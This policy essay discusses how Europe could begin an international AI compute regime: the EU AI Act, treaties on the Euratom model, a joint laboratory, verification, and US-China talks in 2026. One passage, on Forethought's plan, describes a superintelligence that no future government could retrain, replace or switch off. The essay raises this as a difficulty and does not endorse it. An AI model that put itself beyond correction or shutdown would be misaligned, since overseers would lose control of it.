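European governments could start parts of a compute regime within a few years by inspecting their own data centres, developing verification methods and signing a treaty that any country could join. But without the United States and China, the regime would not cover most of the world's frontier AI. In 2026 neither government showed any sign of wanting to put its compute under joint control, although the two governments did begin talking about AI risks, and the heads of several American laboratories asked for a slower pace.

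### What the EU can do under existing law

The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so the European Commission could not order France to declare the chips at a military base. The EU has much stronger powers over trade and products sold in its single market. Its main AI law, the AI Act, applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is optimistic, the 200,000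 chips at xAI's Colossus site in early 2025 could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 hours. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law unless the European Parliament or the member states object, so it could respond fairly quickly as algorithms improve.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. A company with €50 billion in revenue would face a fine of at most €1.5 billion, which might not deter it if it expected to build superintelligence. Losing its European customers would probably hurt it more than the fine.

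But the Act mostly covers models that companies sell, and the projects that MSADS is mainly meant to stop might never produce a model for sale. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, along with AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It would probably not cover a California laboratory that kept its most capable model for its own research. It also does not require anyone to register chips, so the EU would need a new law for that.

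### What would need a treaty

A body like the IOCCR, with power to switch off compute in its member countries, would need a treaty between states, because the switches would affect national security and Britain is outside the EU. Nine or more EU member states can use the EU's institutions for a project the others decline to join, but not in trade policy, where the EU acts as a whole. Joint EU sanctions against a country with a dangerous AI project would need the agreement of all 27 governments.

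The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, shows how much control European governments have accepted over a civilian technology. The six members of the Coal and Steel Community founded it in 1957. Its inspectors can enter any place that handles civilian nuclear material, see the records and question the staff. If someone refuses, the European Commission can seek a court order, and in an emergency it can issue the order itself. Euratom legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use, although companies hold and use them. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can take its material away or put it under outside administration for up to four months. The Commission put a German fuel plant at Lingen under administration in 1990.

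A compute treaty could copy this division between ownership and use. A shared body would legally own the largest clusters and companies would keep running them, which would be much less disruptive than moving the chips to a few international sites. Euratom's main gap is that inspectors cannot follow material that a state has set aside for defence. A compute treaty would need to avoid this exemption, because otherwise a government could escape inspection by moving a frontier project to a military base.

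Euratom also started before there was a global system to join, and its inspectors were at work about ten years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The Soviet Union objected that Western Europeans would be inspecting themselves. Under an agreement signed in 1973, the IAEA relied partly on Euratom's work but also made its own checks. A European compute inspectorate could likewise start before a global system exists, and China would presumably insist on the right to check the inspectorate's work, as the IAEA checked Euratom's.

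### A small coalition open to everyone

Europe could take on four main roles, and could combine some of them. The costs and timescales here are rough estimates.

| Role | Cost | Timescale | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder of a small coalition | Tens of millions of euros a year for staff and inspectors, plus any American or Chinese retaliation | Two to ten years | The members have little frontier AI to restrain |
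| Partner in a joint laboratory | About $3 billion in chips for a first model, and tens of billions to keep up | Several years | It adds another frontier developer |
| Supplier of verification | Hundreds of millions of euros | A few years for prototypes, perhaps decades before a treaty uses them | Rivals may not see Europe as neutral |
| Holder of a capability below the frontier | Not costed by its proponents, but meant to be far cheaper than full independence | A few years to prepare, then months in a crisis | It protects Europe without restraining anyone else |

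*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* suggests that the founders could be Europe's largest economies or even just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Canada, Japan and South Korea might follow, and ideally the United States and China would too. The Benelux countries are a plausible choice because the Netherlands licenses ASML's exports and Belgium hosts imec.

Those three countries have done something similar. In 1985 they signed the Schengen Agreement with France and West Germany, outside the European Community's institutions, to abolish checks at their shared borders. The checks ended only in 1995, but most of Europe later joined on terms the founders had written. However, the Schengen founders would have benefited from open borders even if nobody else had joined, whereas the founders of a compute coalition would submit to inspections while the most dangerous projects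 continued elsewhere.

MSADS proposes that members combine their separate positions in the chip supply chain and use them to bargain for access to frontier models and for those models to be safer. Members might also mediate between Washington and Beijing. They would need a way to share the losses if one of them faced retaliation. The Dutch government had no such support when China cut off Nexperia's chips in 2025. A compensation fund would be a useful first project because it would make members' later threats more believable.

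### A joint laboratory

The usual model for a joint laboratory is CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for an AI version. (Adrien Abecassis, the first author, is not the David Abecassis who writes on MAIM.) The possible members are "bridge powers", the paper's term for mid-sized economies that could develop frontier models if they pooled their resources.

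By their figures, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. The EU's share of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would be 800,000, eight times the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. But American companies own some of those chips, and OpenAI alone had more than twice as many. Abecassis and colleagues accept that members would probably have to invest much more to keep up. In their plan, members would share the first stage of training and then bet on promising methods that do not depend on having the most hardware.

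The blueprint also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes people who left for American laboratories years ago. The blueprint aims to bring them home with an inspiring and well-funded project. It identifies likely customers in industries that need reliable AI and want control over it.

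The blueprint's summary gives no total cost. An H100 chip cost about $31,000 in 2025. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost $3.1 billion, and matching OpenAI's stock of chips would cost about $54 billion, roughly thirty years of CERN's budget. Newer chips offer more computing power for the money, but buildings, electricity and staff would add a lot to the bill. The European Commission has already announced €20 billion for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A memo quoted in the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that bridge powers can still afford to train a frontier model together, "but the window is closing".

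Leicht is more doubtful. He notes that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic, which suggests that even rich companies see little commercial value in being second-best. He thinks middle powers are not set up to compete at the frontier, but he regards any sovereign strategy that doesn't aim for the frontier as "sovereignty theatre". Airbus, the other precedent in the blueprint, took more than thirty years to overtake Boeing in deliveries. A European AI project would not have that long if AI began to improve itself.

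CERN's rules would also need changing. Its convention requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work, and a joint AI laboratory could not safely publish the weights of a dangerous model. More importantly, a laboratory that caught up would add another developer at the frontier. Uppsala University's researchers argue that access to other people's models does not make them safe, and that countries need a say in how developers train and oversee models and how fast they proceed. A joint laboratory would give its members that say over their own models. It would influence American models only if Washington wanted something from the laboratory, or if the laboratory agreed in advance to stop when others did.

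### Verification and a reserve capability

Europe could instead develop the inspection methods that rivals would need. Arms control offers a precedent. In 1976, Sweden proposed an international group of experts, including Americans and Soviets, which began working out how to detect underground nuclear tests with seismometers. The group ran worldwide trials, and its methods were ready when governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Even with good verification methods available, the United States and China never ratified the treaty.

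A European site could check an AI laboratory's records by rerunning samples of its computing work. Rerunning 1 percent of OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025 would have taken about 17,400 H100-equivalents, or $540 million of chips, but a first trial could be far smaller. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends that Europe start now on a high-security data centre under its own control, because such sites take years to build. The skills needed to secure that centre could also protect a verification site, where American and Chinese companies would have to trust the hosts with their secrets.

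Beijing might not trust EU countries as hosts, since most belong to NATO and the Dutch government has restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China for years under American pressure. Switzerland or Singapore might be more acceptable, with European engineers supplying part of the equipment. Even so, verification research would cost far less than a competitive joint laboratory and would help under nearly every plan.

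In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, published in the American online magazine Lawfare, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) propose a different safeguard for Europe. They want it to have AI "latency", the ability to build a good enough model soon after losing access to the best ones. They compare this to Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has the plutonium and the industry to make them fairly quickly. Full independence from foreign technology would take an estimated $300 billion and ten years, which they consider unrealistic.

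A group of willing countries would maintain a permanent laboratory to adapt open models, as Singapore does with its SEA-LION programme. They would share data and computers, train engineers and practise switching government services from one supplier to another. They would also agree in advance what counts as a crisis, in an AI version of NATO's mutual defence clause. The American order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users, which came a month after the article appeared, would have been an obvious trigger.

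The nuclear analogy is imperfect because a simple atomic bomb built in a hurry would still frighten an enemy, whereas a model a year behind the frontier might be of little use against much better ones. The plan also depends on American and Chinese companies continuing to publish open models, although Europe could keep any it had already copied. Latency would help a compute regime because European governments could risk a dispute with Washington if hospitals and ministries could keep working through it. It would not directly stop a dangerous project abroad.

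### Forethought's advice to middle powers

Forethought recommends a strategy that conflicts with much of MSADS. It expects American companies to build superintelligence first and thinks middle powers would struggle to catch up, so it advises them not to try. Instead, it says they should help the United States compete with China and demand lasting access to frontier AI in return, on equal terms for their companies and comparable terms for their armed forces.

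To give the United States more to lose from cutting off their access to AI, they could host data centres for American AI companies, buy shares in them and become major customers. If Washington still refused access, they would need to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside mainstream opinion today. Later, they would demand kill switches on American data centres, so that a US government that broke its promise of access would lose the computers too. They should also build factories, robots and energy supplies, which become more valuable when combined with AI, and keep nuclear forces that could survive a first strike.

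If all this failed to keep middle powers strong, they would press for a slowdown, and for a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush other countries. Forethought acknowledges that an American promise to build such an AI would be binding only if no future American government could retrain, replace or switch it off. The United States would therefore have to give the AI a great deal of power permanently. Such a promise would also be hard to check, much as it is hard to predict who would win a civil war.

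The first half of the plan is more practical, but the events of June 2026 weaken it. The American order barred foreign nationals wherever they were, so a data centre in France would not have kept French customers connected. The threat to supply China is also weak because American law can block ASML's exports. Kill switches would give middle powers a real guarantee, but they are the part of the plan Washington would resist most. They resemble the off-switches in MSADS, except that Forethought's are meant to protect access to AI rather than stop its development.

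Forethought's advice would probably speed up American AI development, since allies would supply sites, money and customers. Forethought acknowledges that keeping middle powers strong could make war and reckless competition more likely, and that alerting them to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner. A European government might still prefer this plan if it feared dependence more than loss of control, but otherwise it would be spending money to increase the risk that worried it most.

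### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips. Within a week, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

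*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which match closely except that the Chinese text uses "AI" and the American one uses "super intelligence". Trump dislikes the term "AI", and on 29 September he signed an order replacing it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). American officials who talk about "super intelligence" or "SI" therefore usually mean AI in general.

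Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

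Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That goes further than a statement by President Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader account, in which Xi urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

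Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may distinguish rules the two leaders agree on from rules an international body imposes. If so, he might accept something like the early stages of Plan A but would almost certainly reject the IOCCR.

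The chip dispute continued throughout. The US tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes export controls as one of the main unresolved disputes. A fourth meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

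The agreements so far cover warnings and talks, and neither the United States nor China has offered to let the other inspect a data centre. Such agreements can still be a useful first step. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles. There may be less time with AI, but governments that cannot exchange a warning about a runaway model are unlikely to trust each other with an off-switch.

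### The laboratories and the White House Accord

Some of the strongest American calls for restraint came from the AI companies. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for external evaluators in the laboratories, industry coordination and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the idea. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

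On 29 September they joined Google, Meta and Nvidia in signing a voluntary accord with Trump. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026)). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) instead gives the January deadline as the date by which an independent committee overseeing the controls would meet. Neither account mentions a limit on computing power or the pace of development.

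Auditors could still give American companies some experience of outsiders examining their work, which a treaty would require on a much larger scale. American law may also change, since Democrats will control Congress in 2027 and, according to the Associated Press, might get some help from sceptical Republicans in passing AI rules. But Trump could veto those rules, and domestic safety rules would not give foreign governments any control over American chips.

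### What would each superpower gain by joining?

A rough calculation with invented values shows why the United States and China might see the offer differently. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 units to a country, losing it is worth nothing, and a shared regime is worth 60. Suppose also that racing carries a risk *c* of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, and that the regime cuts this risk to *c*/3. A country with a probability *p* of winning expects *p* × 100 × (1 − *c*) from racing and 60 × (1 − *c*/3) from the regime.

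| Chance of winning the race | Joins if it thinks the risk of disaster from racing exceeds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 43% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 30% | Joins at any level of risk |

Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four. On these figures, an American government that shared his view would join if it thought its chance of winning was 70 percent, but not if it thought it was 90 percent. The Trump administration appears confident of winning and relaxed about the risk. Bessent said there was "no turning back" and described American laboratories as the country's "shield" against foreign AI (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026)). He also thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips.

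The calculation supports MSADS's argument for starting early, because a country becomes harder to recruit as it grows more confident of winning. It may also explain why China, which is behind, speaks more warmly about cooperation than the United States does. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. But American officials can make the same calculation and conclude that Beijing wants a regime mainly to slow the United States. Only inspections inside China could dispel that suspicion, and China has not publicly offered them.

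The value of 60 is also a high estimate of what MSADS would be worth to the United States. A quota based largely on population would take away most of the American lead, so the regime might be worth much less to Washington than to Beijing. If it were worth 40 units to the United States, and the United States had a 70 percent chance of winning, it would join only if it put the risk of disaster above 53 percent. A frightening accident could change American minds about the risk, but European governments could more easily change the terms, for example by letting the quotas shift over many years.

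### A coalition without either superpower

A coalition without the United States or China would restrain its own members and, to a limited extent, foreign companies that sell to them. Even if every other country joined, the coalition's off-switches would reach only about 18 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's figures. Companies can also avoid European rules by keeping their products out of the European market. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

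The coalition's members could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, but the effect would take about a year to appear, and a government close to building superintelligence might not care. The coalition would be more useful as preparation. Its members could test inspections on one another's data centres, agree how to share losses and have a treaty ready if a crisis changed opinion in Washington or Beijing.

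Recruiting members has already become harder. On 15 November the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI technology and its supply chains, as ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports. Britain, Japan, South Korea and India signed, but no EU country did. MSADS proposes Britain as one of its three founders and suggests Japan and South Korea as early members, and the middle-power agreement probably could not take effect without India. These four countries could still join such a regime, but they would be reluctant to join an embargo against the United States, which leads the group that signed the declaration.

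### A coalition with the United States

Bringing in the United States would raise the coalition's share of compute to about 90 percent. According to MSADS, a group that included the leading developers could pause when AI began to automate AI research and use the time to make those systems safe. If global cooperation comes too late, the author guesses that the second-best plan is a joint frontier project, led by the United States, that would stop at the same point.

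He also warns that a coalition could backfire if it gave the United States a large lead. Its members might stop offering China a place and press their advantage, and China might respond with sabotage or worse. The history of satellite communications offers some support for both the hope and the warning. When Western countries founded Intelsat in 1964, an American company held about 61 percent of it. Other members later negotiated a 40 percent limit on any one country's vote, which made the lopsided partnership fairer. But the Soviet Union stayed out and started its own network in 1971.

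Europe's computers alone would hardly speed up the race. Adding the EU's 5 percent to America's 75 percent would give the alliance about 7 percent more compute than the United States has now. At recent growth rates, the United States adds that much in less than a month. Two other effects would matter more. A tighter European ban on equipment for China could lengthen the American lead, and joining would signal that the rest of the rich world had sided with the United States.

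A longer US lead would let Washington pause for longer, but the administration's statements suggest that it would use the extra time to move further ahead. A US-led coalition formed on present terms would therefore be more likely to speed up the race than to slow it.

The risk would be lower if the treaty limited American training runs from the first day, let China join on the same terms and enabled Chinese inspectors to verify the limits. Washington would probably refuse those conditions at present. European governments could still write them into a small treaty of their own and refuse either to pool compute with the United States or to tighten export controls on its behalf until it accepted them. They would risk losing access to American AI, so they would first need a fallback like the one Ward-Jackson and McBride propose.
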